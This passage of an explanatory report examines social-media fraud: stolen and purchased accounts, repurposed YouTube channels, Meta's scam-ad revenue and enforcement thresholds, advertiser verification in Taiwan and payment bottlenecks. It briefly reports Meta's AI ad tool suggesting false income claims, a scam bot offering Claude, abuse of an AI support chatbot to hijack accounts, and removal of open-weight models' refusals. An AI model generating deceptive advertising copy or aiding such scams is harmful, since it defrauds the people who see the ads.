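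Even so, very few readers tried to pay. The completed transfers and Coinbase's blocked customers come to about 1,500 attempts. If 10 million people saw the tweets, which is probably too low given how many followers the accounts had, roughly one in 6,600 viewers tried to pay. That is a much smaller share than the 0.1% assumed in the earlier examples, but the offer was far-fetched and available for only a few hours. A believable recommendation for an ordinary product might have persuaded more people and cost each of them less.

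O'Connor, one of the attackers, received a five-year prison sentence in the US for the Twitter scam and other crimes. The High Court ordered the recovery of about £4.1 million in cryptocurrency linked to him, but that is far more than the scam brought in, and much of it dates from months before it.

### Hijackings in 2026

In 2026, attackers again took over accounts through a platform's customer support. They abused Meta's AI support chatbot to steal more than 20,000 Instagram accounts, according to *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen using AI support* (Fadilpašić, 2026). *Instagram hack impacted more than 20,000 users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta notified the affected users.

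In Britain, losses from social media hacking rose by more than 400% to £6.3 million, according to Eastern Eye's *Social Media Hacking Losses Surge 400% in UK to £6.3m* (2026). Both the Instagram count and the British losses cover users in general, so they don't show how many influencers lost their accounts or how many followers saw a fraudulent post.

### The trade in accounts

Many owners are willing to sell their accounts. The trade is not necessarily illegal, but it breaks the platforms' rules. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 websites between February and June 2024. Their asking prices totaled more than $64 million, with a median of $157.

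*Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) studied one of the largest of these marketplaces more closely. It had 25,404 listings, including old ones, with a combined asking price of $366.7 million. Much of that total is unrealistic, since 16 sellers had listings priced above $1 million. The researchers found sale prices for only 1,590 transactions, which averaged $731 and totaled $1.16 million. Other sales happen privately, and the researchers suspect that the public ones involve smaller and cheaper accounts.

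The fraudster in the earlier example, who sells a worthless investment for $2,000, would recover the $731 cost of an account from the first victim. The seller of a useless $20 cream would need 37 buyers. Some account sellers also add fake followers, so an account's buyer may get a smaller audience than advertised.

### Finding repurposed YouTube channels

To study what happens to accounts after a sale, Cuevas and colleagues chose YouTube, where every channel has a permanent identifier. This allowed them to follow a channel even after its owner changed its name, description and videos.

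From October 2024 to March 2025, they collected 4,641 YouTube channels listed on the marketplace and checked each one about every three days. They also took a random sample of about 1.4 million channels from Social Blade, an analytics site that tracks more than 68 million, and recorded them in January and March 2025.

The researchers counted a channel as repurposed only if a reader could see no connection between its old and new names. The new description also could not refer to the old identity, reuse text from the old description or link to the same websites or accounts. For example, a change from @HealthReporter to @TheHealthReporter would not count, but a change to @247News might.

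The researchers used GPT-4o to apply this definition to the channels. They checked a tenth of its decisions on the Social Blade channels by hand and agreed with 95.5% of them. It wrongly marked as repurposed 4.9% of the channels that had kept their identity and missed 3.8% of the repurposed ones.

| | Marketplace | Social Blade sample |
|---|---|---|
| Channels examined | 4,641 | About 1.4 million |
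| Repurposed | 1,024 (22%) | About 3,400 (0.25%) |
| Subscribers of repurposed channels | 193 million | 44 million |

(The paper gives the first share as 23%, which doesn't match its own totals.)

The 44 million subscribers belong to the 1,074 repurposed channels in the Social Blade sample that had more than 1,000 subscribers each. More than two-thirds of the repurposed channels had smaller audiences. Subscriber totals count a person once for every channel they subscribe to.

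A rate of 0.25% in three months implies more than 160,000 repurposed channels among the 68 million that Social Blade tracks. If the rate stayed constant, about 1% of channels would change identity each year. Some of those changes will not involve a sale, since an owner can also switch a channel to a new subject.

### What the channels went on to promote

After the change, 545 of the 1,024 marketplace channels (53%) carried what the researchers call policy-sensitive content, on subjects that YouTube's rules regulate because of their potential for abuse. Of these, 374 carried ideological content, such as politics, news or religion, and 286 carried financial content, such as cryptocurrency or gambling, with some carrying both. One channel with 1.19 million subscribers switched from entertaining facts, mostly in videos made with AI tools, to political news.

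The remaining channels changed less worryingly. A sports page became a musician's page, and an entertainment channel became an influencer's travel vlog.

Comparing repurposed channels with a random sample of others shows which subjects are unusually common:

| Share of channels with this content | Repurposed, marketplace | Repurposed, Social Blade | Not repurposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 11.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
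| Gambling | 5.6% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Investing and other ways to make money | 16.2% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| Politics | 21.7% | 17.1% | 18.7% |
| Health | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.3% |
| AI-generated videos | 11.2% | 6.6% | 2.2% |
| Income from outside YouTube | 34.7% | 37.2% | 43.2% |

Cryptocurrency content was about eight times as common among the marketplace channels as among ordinary ones. Cryptocurrency promoters were also unusually common among the people who bought Twitter badges. Health content was less common in repurposed channels, which is mildly reassuring about medicines and supplements, though Cuevas and colleagues suggest the reason may be that YouTube polices health content more strictly.

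The last row includes links to products on other websites, business contact details and invitations to private groups. Repurposed channels had these less often than ordinary channels. But once the researchers accounted for other differences, the marketplace channels were more likely to have them, so the raw shares are hard to interpret. A hidden payment for praising a product would not appear in this row.

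The labels come from titles and descriptions, and the researchers did not judge whether any video was false or harmful, so a channel labelled as cryptocurrency may or may not be fraudulent. The study shows that buyers often move purchased audiences towards subjects where fraud is common, but it does not measure how much fraud there was.

### Whether subscribers left and YouTube acted

On average, the repurposed channels gained subscribers over the 12 weeks after the change, often substantially. Marketplace channels that kept their identity grew only slightly. Cuevas and colleagues conclude that most subscribers probably didn't notice the change.

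Their figures are net totals, so they don't show how many of the original subscribers stayed. A channel that lost 10,000 of them and attracted 15,000 new ones would show a gain of 5,000. Subscribers may also notice a change without bothering to leave, or may have stopped watching years ago. In that case the buyer gets fewer viewers than subscribers.

Followers sometimes notice when an account is repurposed. In 2022 more than 22,000 Twitter users in Paraguay found that an account they had followed for information about vaccination sites was now affiliated with the ruling party. Its owners had allegedly sold it. Users complained, newspapers reported it, and the owners removed the account within days.

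YouTube rarely intervened. About 85% of the marketplace channels were still online after 200 days, and repurposed channels disappeared no more often than the others. Owners may have deleted some of the missing 15% themselves.

That rate is higher than normal, though. In the Social Blade sample, 3.3% of channels disappeared between the two recordings, roughly 80 days apart. At a constant rate, about 8% would disappear in 200 days, half the marketplace figure. YouTube may therefore catch some channels for sale, or their owners may be quicker to delete them. The researchers could not see whether YouTube had also stopped channels from earning advertising revenue, a milder penalty than removal.

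### Reputation as a restraint

An established influencer has a reason to behave well, because followers and brands remember misconduct. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) examined how far this restraint works in politics. It draws on interviews with 72 people, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants, conducted in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections.

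Reputation mattered to some of them. Balram Vishwakarma, who founded an Indian social media marketing firm and runs a successful Instagram page, said he had considered making quick money when he was younger. He decided against it because the industry is small and nobody would hire him if they found out.

Content farms have less to lose. They publish in bulk to attract an audience, then earn advertising revenue from it or sell it to someone who wants to distribute a message. An account's past posts can lower its price. One interviewee hired an operation to post supportive comments and discovered that the same accounts had supported the party she opposed, which made them less believable. But a seller can usually delete old posts and change an account's name before a sale, so the buyer's audience never sees the history.

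Daepp and colleagues use these findings to dispute the argument, made by Kapoor and Narayanan among others, that distribution is the main obstacle for people with misleading content. Political campaigns overcame this obstacle by hiring influencers, paying content farms and messaging voters directly. The objection is a good one where the advertiser has money, but it doesn't show that distribution is cheap, and the interviews can't establish how many people these methods reached.

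The argument about reputation applies fairly well to commerce. Vishwakarma feared losing marketing work, and a disposable account is as useful to a seller of counterfeit handbags as it is to a propagandist. Daepp and colleagues note that fraudulent advertisers don't need a lasting reputation and are already breaking the law, so using AI adds little to their legal risk.

Other parts apply less well to advertising. Someone who wants to change opinions can succeed without further contact with the audience, but a seller has to collect money, which gives banks and exchanges a chance to intervene, as Coinbase did. The interviewees were mostly experts describing what they had seen, and the researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan. The interviews show that a market for audiences exists, but not how large it is or how often advertisers use it.

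Reputation is also a weak restraint on influencers who hide payments, since nobody can punish what they don't notice.

### What generated text adds

In the 2020 takeover, the attackers did not try to sound like Obama or Gates. Language models can now imitate some people's short messages quite well, although longer texts are still harder. An account's new operator could use a model to write covert advertisements in the former owner's style.

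Imitating the former owner convincingly helps more when that owner doesn't object. If an account is stolen, the owner may notice within hours, however convincing the posts are. If followers would have become suspicious after a day and a good imitation would fool them for a month, the imitation still gains the thief nothing when the owner recovers the account after three hours. But when the owner has sold the account willingly, nobody complains, and followers' suspicion may be the only thing that ends the deception.

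None of the cases here is an example of this. The Twitter attackers posted a crude scam, and the YouTube channels dropped their old identities. *Chameleon Channels* would have missed any such case, because its definition requires a new name. An account whose buyer kept the name, subject and tone would not count as repurposed, even if every post was now an advertisement.

There is better evidence that AI helps people build audiences to sell. After accounting for other features, Cuevas and colleagues found that channels with AI-generated content had roughly three times the odds of belonging to the repurposed marketplace group, and nearly twice the odds in the Social Blade sample. These figures rely on creators' disclosures of AI use, and some of the videos may date from after the sale. But if AI makes it cheap to run a channel of entertaining facts, more people can grow such channels and sell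 them. An advertiser can then buy an audience that AI-generated content attracted, even if the advertisements need no AI.

Generated text can also make a campaign harder to spot. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that ChatGPT supplied more varied captions than a hired writer would, and that people notice posts are sponsored when the captions lack variety. Twitter could easily remove the 2020 tweets because they repeated the same phrases. Varied wording would have made that harder, though blocking the bitcoin addresses would have worked just as well.

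### Checks when an account changes

Cuevas and colleagues recommend telling subscribers when a large channel substantially changes its identity, and letting anyone see its previous names. Neither they nor Daepp and colleagues tested whether these measures would reduce fraud, but the study gives some idea of how practical they would be.

About 10,200 channels in the Social Blade sample changed their handles in three months, and roughly a third of those were repurposed. A fresh identity check after every change would mostly affect people who had made a minor edit. Platforms could use GPT-4o to choose which channels to check. Its error rates imply that about nine in ten of the channels it marked were repurposed, a much better result than any detector achieved on covert advertisements in RedNote posts. Repurposed channels are easier to detect because the platform can compare the old profile with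 the new one.

Correctly flagging a channel as repurposed doesn't prove wrongdoing, since nearly half of the repurposed marketplace channels showed no policy-sensitive content. Notifying subscribers is therefore a better response than automatic removal. It would let them decide whether to keep following a channel that has switched, for example, from cat videos to cryptocurrency.

An identity check could show a platform that an account had changed hands, and it would make the new operator easier to trace. Daepp and colleagues report a possible example of traceability deterring misuse. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs, a speech-generation program, after the company introduced a fee of $1 a month. The fee was trivial, but it linked users to their payment accounts. This is the fact-checkers' impression, and the company may have made other changes at the same time.

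Checks triggered by a name change would still miss a buyer who keeps the old name. A platform might notice other signs, such as a new payment account or log-ins from another country, but these can also appear when an influencer changes banks, travels or hires an assistant. A former owner who cooperates can pass an identity check and let the buyer keep posting.

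## Paid advertising and the sale of illicit products

A seller without followers can buy an advertisement from a platform and reach strangers within hours. For someone with an illicit product, this is the simplest way to find an audience. Platforms also have the most control over this route, because they take the money, review the advertisement and can demand proof of who is paying before anyone sees it.

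Much of what outsiders know about Meta's use of this control comes from internal documents that Reuters reported on in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles.

### The price of an audience

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and dubious health products. "Higher risk" scam advertisements, which showed clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion of these every day.

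Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it counted many legitimate advertisements and the true figure was lower, but he declined to give that figure. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. The number of removals is hard to interpret because it rises when enforcement improves or when fraudsters submit more advertisements. The fall in user reports is better evidence, though people don't report scams they fail to recognise.

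The two estimates for higher-risk advertisements give a rough price for reaching people:

**$7 billion ÷ (15 billion × 365) ≈ $0.0013 per view**

An unknown seller could therefore spend about $640 to get 500,000 views, as many as the well-known influencer's post got in the earlier example. People may be less willing to buy from a stranger, but even if only one viewer in 10,000 did, the seller of the useless $20 cream would take in $1,000 and the seller of the fraudulent $2,000 investment would take in $100,000. The price is an average that combines estimates from different documents, but it suggests that reaching enough people is not a serious obstacle for a fraudster whose advertisements get through.

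Many fraudulent shops have few followers of their own. *LOKI* (2025), a study of 52,493 scam websites, found that only about a quarter linked to an Instagram profile. Roughly half of the linked profiles had fewer than 500 followers, and over 90% had fewer than 5,000. The study collected these sites through search queries, so the sample may favour sellers who rely on search engines.

### When Meta bans an advertiser

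Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. If the probability is lower but the advertiser still looks like a scammer, Meta charges the advertiser a higher price for advertisements, which Meta calls a "penalty bid".

A threshold like this implies a judgment about which mistake is worse. If *p* is the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, a ban does more good than harm when

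***p* × harm from a fraudster who stays > (1 − *p*) × harm from banning an honest advertiser**

Banning advertisers at a 95% probability of fraud balances the expected harms only if banning one honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting one fraudster stay. A small business can suffer badly from losing its advertising, but it can usually appeal, and a fraudster can take someone's life savings. If the software's probabilities are accurate, the threshold is therefore hard to justify by users' interests.

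Penalty bids make the policy somewhat less lenient, because advertisers charged a higher price reach fewer people for the same money. Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly. But a surcharge, like the $8 fee for Twitter's badge, deters cream sellers more than investment fraudsters.

In the first half of 2025, Meta also did not allow the team that vetted questionable advertisers to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million. That is roughly 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk". Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

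Some evidence suggests that Meta could have done more. In 2024 it set up a team to reduce scams and other banned advertising from China. The share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned advertisements fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

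### A reporter's test

In November 2025 Horwitz used paid Facebook and Instagram advertisements to ask people if they wanted a weekly return of 10%, which compounds to more than 14,000% over a year. The advertisements ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people in the US, Europe, India and Brazil. Within four days Horwitz had received more than three dozen inquiries, including one from a man who had been up all night looking for work. He told everyone who replied that he was a reporter and that such returns were too good to be true.

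He had planned to spend about $300. If he spent it all, he paid about $8 per inquiry and about $15 per thousand people reached, which is over ten times the average price per thousand views calculated above. Not every inquiry leads to a purchase, but a fraudster selling a $2,000 investment could afford many inquiries at $8 each.

The test probably exaggerates how easily an ordinary advertiser could do this. Horwitz used agencies with access to accounts that Meta's software does not immediately block, because a person is supposed to review them first. When he tried without such an agency, Meta's systems shut down the flagged advertisements.

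It also provides the clearest example of generated text in this kind of advertising. Horwitz had deliberately limited his wording to a question, but Meta's AI tool offered him ten alternatives. One contained the question "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of a steady weekly income from a "proven system", which Horwitz did not have. He rejected the suggestions because some broke Reuters' rules against making false statements.

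AdLlama produced a 6.7% gain in clicks. Nobody has published a comparable figure for scams, but wording that makes people click on an honest advertisement may well work for a dishonest one.

### Endorsements that nobody gave

Many fraudulent advertisements use a famous person's face. They can work even when the advertiser's account is a day old, because viewers trust the celebrity and may never look at the account. This weakens the premise that only posts from credible accounts do real harm.

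In several US lawsuits, investors say that advertisements on Facebook and Instagram led them to buy penny stocks, the shares of very small companies, at inflated prices. The schemers already owned the shares and sold them as the victims bought. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) names two of the people in the advertisements, the television investor Kevin O'Leary and Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America. The FBI seized $214 million in proceeds from another Chinese stock scheme that used Facebook and Instagram advertisements.

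In the penny-stock case, *Bouck v. Meta*, the investors allege that Meta's AI tools generated some of the text and images, but no court has established whether they did. In other cases, the author of the text is unknown. For example, Meta staff found that an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister had placed $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam advertisements, and noted that the company's policies would not have flagged it. Stone said that Meta removed the advertisements for other reasons.

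Celebrity scams attract attention because of their faked videos and voices, which probably matter more than the caption. A person could easily write the one or two sentences that promise a high return, so a language model is more useful for producing hundreds of variants or translating the offer.

### Who is responsible for generated text

Whether a model wrote the text can matter a good deal in court. Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish, but it doesn't protect a platform that helped create the content. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) compares two rulings that the same judge issued on 24 March 2026.

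In *Bouck*, the judge let the case continue because Meta had allegedly generated some of the false statements. He wrote that fraudsters had supplied the idea, but Meta had created the resulting language. He also rejected the argument that Meta couldn't have known about the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. His reason was that Meta had chosen to use software.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses appeared in similar advertisements argued that Meta had amplified the ads. The judge dismissed the case because he considered amplification a neutral service, and the fraudsters alone had chosen the content.

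The *Bouck* investors lost in June. The judge reasoned that if Meta had helped write false statements that persuaded people to buy shares, the case was about securities fraud, and a 1998 federal law bars such suits under state law. Another judge applied the same reasoning to two related cases in July. The law covers only securities, so it might not protect Meta from a similar suit over a fake medicine. American Banker reports that a case brought by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, whose likeness appeared in cryptocurrency scams, is ongoing. Goldman told the publication that he considers the Section 230 rulings against Meta outliers.

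Governments have also sued Meta over scam advertisements. California's Santa Clara County did so in May 2026, alleging that Meta profited from them (Fortune, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue. Its complaint covers fake investments and "ineffective or dangerous health supplements", among other things (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

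On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of scam advertisements had received billions of views in the EU. It criticises Meta for failing to study known tactics, such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures, and for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

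The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, which would have been about $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue. That exceeds the estimated $7 billion a year that Meta earns from higher-risk scam advertisements. In its own documents, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, much less than it would lose by giving up that revenue.

### Compulsory advertiser verification

The Commission suggests verifying advertisers' identities as one remedy. Unlike a badge, verification doesn't depend on viewers noticing or understanding anything. It also makes returning under a new name harder for a banned advertiser.

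Google began introducing verification for all advertisers in 2020 and says it has verified more than 90% of them. Meta estimated in its documents that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by turning away those it would have to reject. The company decided to accept universal verification only where the law required it. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation.

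Taipei Times (2025) reports that a Taiwanese anti-fraud law, in force since July 2024, requires social media companies to verify advertisers and to remove fraudulent advertisements by a deadline once officials notify them. Regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

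The available figures differ a great deal:

| What changed | Reported fall |
|---|---|
| Scam advertisements immediately after verification in Taiwan and Singapore, in Meta's tests | Up to 29% |
| Investment scam advertisements in Taiwan, according to its digital ministry | 96% |
| Advertisements in Taiwan that impersonate someone, according to the ministry | 94% |
| Reported telecom and online fraud cases in Taiwan, August 2024 to July 2026 | 43% |
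| Losses from such fraud in the same period | 71% |

The first figure is the best estimate of the effect of verification alone, because the ministry's figures also include the effects of fines, a public reporting service and software that scans for scams. Taipei Times (2025) reports that fake celebrity advertisements fell from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000, and that the ministry credited AI detection. Taiwan introduced several measures at about the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

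The police figures in the last two rows, as reported by KOCPC, are weaker evidence about advertising because they cover many kinds of fraud. They also begin just after the law took effect. In a 2026 survey by GASA, an anti-scam organisation, people in Taiwan reported substantially more exposure to scams through social media and messaging apps. Fraudsters may have moved from paid advertisements to ordinary posts and private messages, where advertiser verification does not apply. The survey and the police figures can both be right if people encounter more scams but lose less money to them.

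### Where the blocked advertisements went

Many fraudsters advertise in several countries at once. When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, its system showed their advertisements more often in the other countries they had chosen. Meta staff wrote that revenue had moved to those countries and that the harm would too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fraudster spends $1,000 a day, divided equally among five countries. If one country requires verification and the system moves its share of the budget to the other four, each of those gets $250 worth of advertisements instead of $200. People in the first country are better off, but the total amount of fraudulent advertising stays the same.

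According to Meta's documents, much of the lost revenue returned this way, but Reuters gives no percentage. Displacement is probably smaller for scams tailored to one country. An advertisement in which a Taiwanese actor recommends a Taiwanese investment group would be nearly useless in Brazil, while a miracle cream can be sold almost anywhere.

Displacement is a reason to require verification in more countries, since each new requirement leaves fewer places for the advertisements to go. In October 2025 Meta announced checks on advertisers who meet its risk criteria and reach people in Thailand, including through global campaigns. Hyde-Carter (2025) explains in *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* that these advertisers must identify who pays for an advertisement and who benefits from it.

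Meta wants verified advertisers to provide 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%, according to The Record. Meta had estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue came from scams and banned goods, so in principle it could meet the target without verifying any of the advertisers responsible.

Verified advertisers can also be dishonest. A Meta analysis found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If this compares total amounts, verified advertisers still produced a third of the problematic advertising. In 2024 Meta verified a group of new Chinese advertising agencies, and half of the advertising they brought in broke Meta's safety rules. Consultants hired by Meta warned that some advertisers use AI to forge identity documents.

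A properly registered company can still be impossible to find. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers, and more than half of its advertisements broke the rules against deceptive practices. Reuters went to the company's listed address and found that the building did not exist.

### Medicines that are legal to sell

Advertiser verification doesn't apply when an influencer promotes a product in an ordinary post. Kresovich and colleagues examined such promotion in a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in November 2025. They collected 740 high-engagement posts from 2023 on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The posts discussed weight-loss and diabetes drugs such as semaglutide, stimulants for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, or biological drugs for autoimmune diseases.

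The researchers classified at least 80.1% of the posts, or about 593, as containing potential undisclosed influencer promotion. They defined this as posts by patients, influencers or healthcare creators that contain marketing elements "but without clear commercial disclosure" (Drug Topics, 2025).

This does not mean that companies paid for 80% of the posts. An unpaid patient who is happy with a drug and tells people to ask their doctor about it could meet the definition, and would have no payment to disclose. The marketing elements must also have been quite broad. *Wave of 'pharma influencers' sidesteps drug marketing rules* (Koehn, 2025) reports that close to a quarter of the posts used promotional language such as "life changing", and just over 15% explicitly told viewers to do something. Even if no post did both, these features would account for only about 40% of the posts, so at least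 half of the 593 must have qualified in some other way.

According to Briefly, Kresovich and colleagues acknowledge that the line between personal experience and hidden marketing is ambiguous. Their measure also doesn't distinguish posts by who or what wrote them. Since the posts date from 2023, language models probably wrote few of them.

The drugs are legal with a prescription. The problem is how people promote them, for example by leaving out the risks or recommending an unapproved use. NORC, the research institute where Kresovich works, found such off-label promotion in up to 85% of relevant posts for some drug types on some platforms.

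Personal stories may be especially effective in promoting medicines. *Prescription Drug Promotion by Social Media Influencers*, a review of 12 articles, describes experiments in which stories about an influencer's illness made people less alert to persuasion and more inclined to seek help. A language model can easily invent such a story, and viewers can't check whether the person posting it ever had the disease.

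To get one of these drugs legally, a viewer has to persuade a doctor, who may know that it is unsuitable, but this safeguard is limited. In a study cited by Mass General Brigham, seven in ten prescribers said patients had asked about a drug they saw on social media, and nearly half had prescribed it.

Selling prescription drugs without a prescription is different because the sale itself is illegal. *Illicit Trade of Prescription Medications Through X (Formerly Twitter) in Japan* examined 549 posts, most sharing a single hashtag. In 170 of them, people were selling, promoting or giving away medicines, and in another 67 they wanted to buy some. Buyers and sellers could find each other through the hashtag, so sellers didn't need a trusted influencer or a paid advertisement.

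### From the click to the payment

An advertisement makes money only when someone buys the product. A fraudster selling counterfeit medicine, for instance, needs a website, a company to host it, a way to take payment and someone to deliver the pills. If any of these is hard to replace, blocking it can stop sales regardless of the advertisement's content or author.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, studied how products advertised in spam email were sold. Most were medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They followed the links and ordered some of the products to see which banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods. A spammer could replace a web address cheaply and quickly, but setting up card payments through a new bank took more time and money, so payment was the best place to intervene.

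The 2011 result depended on products that people bought by card from a website. It applies less well to some of the frauds common on social media today:

| What the victim buys | What the fraudster needs after the click | Where someone could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit medicine or handbag | Website, payment and delivery | Card company, web host or customs |
| Fraudulent investment | Website or chat group, and payment | Bank or cryptocurrency exchange |
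| Shares in a penny-stock scheme | Chat group, and a market on which to sell shares | Stockbroker, exchange or regulator |

Investment fraud needs no supplier or delivery, which removes one of the bottlenecks. In the penny-stock schemes, victims buy real shares rather than paying the fraudster directly, and the fraudster profits by selling at the inflated price. A bank may see nothing unusual in the victim's payment, though share sales leave records that can help investigators recover the money.

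Cryptocurrency and foreign bank accounts make it harder to recover money lost to scams. Reuters describes a Canadian air force recruiter whose Facebook account was hijacked by people who used it to claim she had made a fortune from cryptocurrency. A former colleague lost C$40,000, and at least four others also lost money. Police traced C$65,000 to Nigeria but doubted they could recover it. It is unclear whether a person or a language model wrote the posts.

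Intermediaries can still stop payments before the money leaves a customer's account, as Coinbase did during the 2020 Twitter hack, when every victim was sending money to the same few addresses. Payments would be harder to block if a fraudster used different accounts for different victims.

Websites are usually a weaker bottleneck because they are easy to replace, but delays can help. In Taiwan, telecom companies warn people who try to visit a site that the authorities have confirmed to be fraudulent, even before the site is blocked, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Real-Time Website Alerts Go Live!*. The European Commission wants Meta to exchange information about suspicious content with banks, which could help the banks recognise fraudulent payments.

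Making platforms share the losses might do more to reduce scam advertising. Meta calculated that proposals in Europe and Britain to make it liable for its users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That liability would give it a reason to ban advertisers well below the 95% threshold.

### What AI developers can prevent

Language model developers can train their models to refuse to write fraudulent advertisements, and can ban customers who keep asking. Their own reports show that fraudsters still use the models. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a Telegram bot for romance scams that had more than 10,000 monthly users and offered Claude as one of its models. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they used it to commit them. Developers can count only the misuse they detect, so the true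 proportions are uncertain.

Refusals work best when a request is obviously fraudulent. An advertisement for a face cream reads much the same whether or not the cream exists, and a request for a moving story about weight loss doesn't show whether the customer will present it as true. A developer may learn more from an account's whole history, for instance if the customer has used it to generate testimonials for the same supplement in the names of 50 different patients. Banning that account would interrupt the campaign and might expose other accounts connected to it.

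A banned customer can switch to a downloadable, or "open-weight", model, which its developer can't supervise or cut off. Other people can remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. The best open-weight models are weaker than the best commercial ones, but a short advertisement doesn't require the best model. El and Zou improved sales pitches with downloadable models of only 8 billion parameters.

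Advertising platforms are in a better position to stop fraudulent text that their own tools produce. In Horwitz's test, Meta knew which advertiser was using its tool, what the product was and where the advertisement would appear. It could have refused to suggest a "proven system" for making money, and the refusal would not have affected anyone's access to other models. Horwitz could still have written the line himself, but Meta would have had another chance to block it during review.
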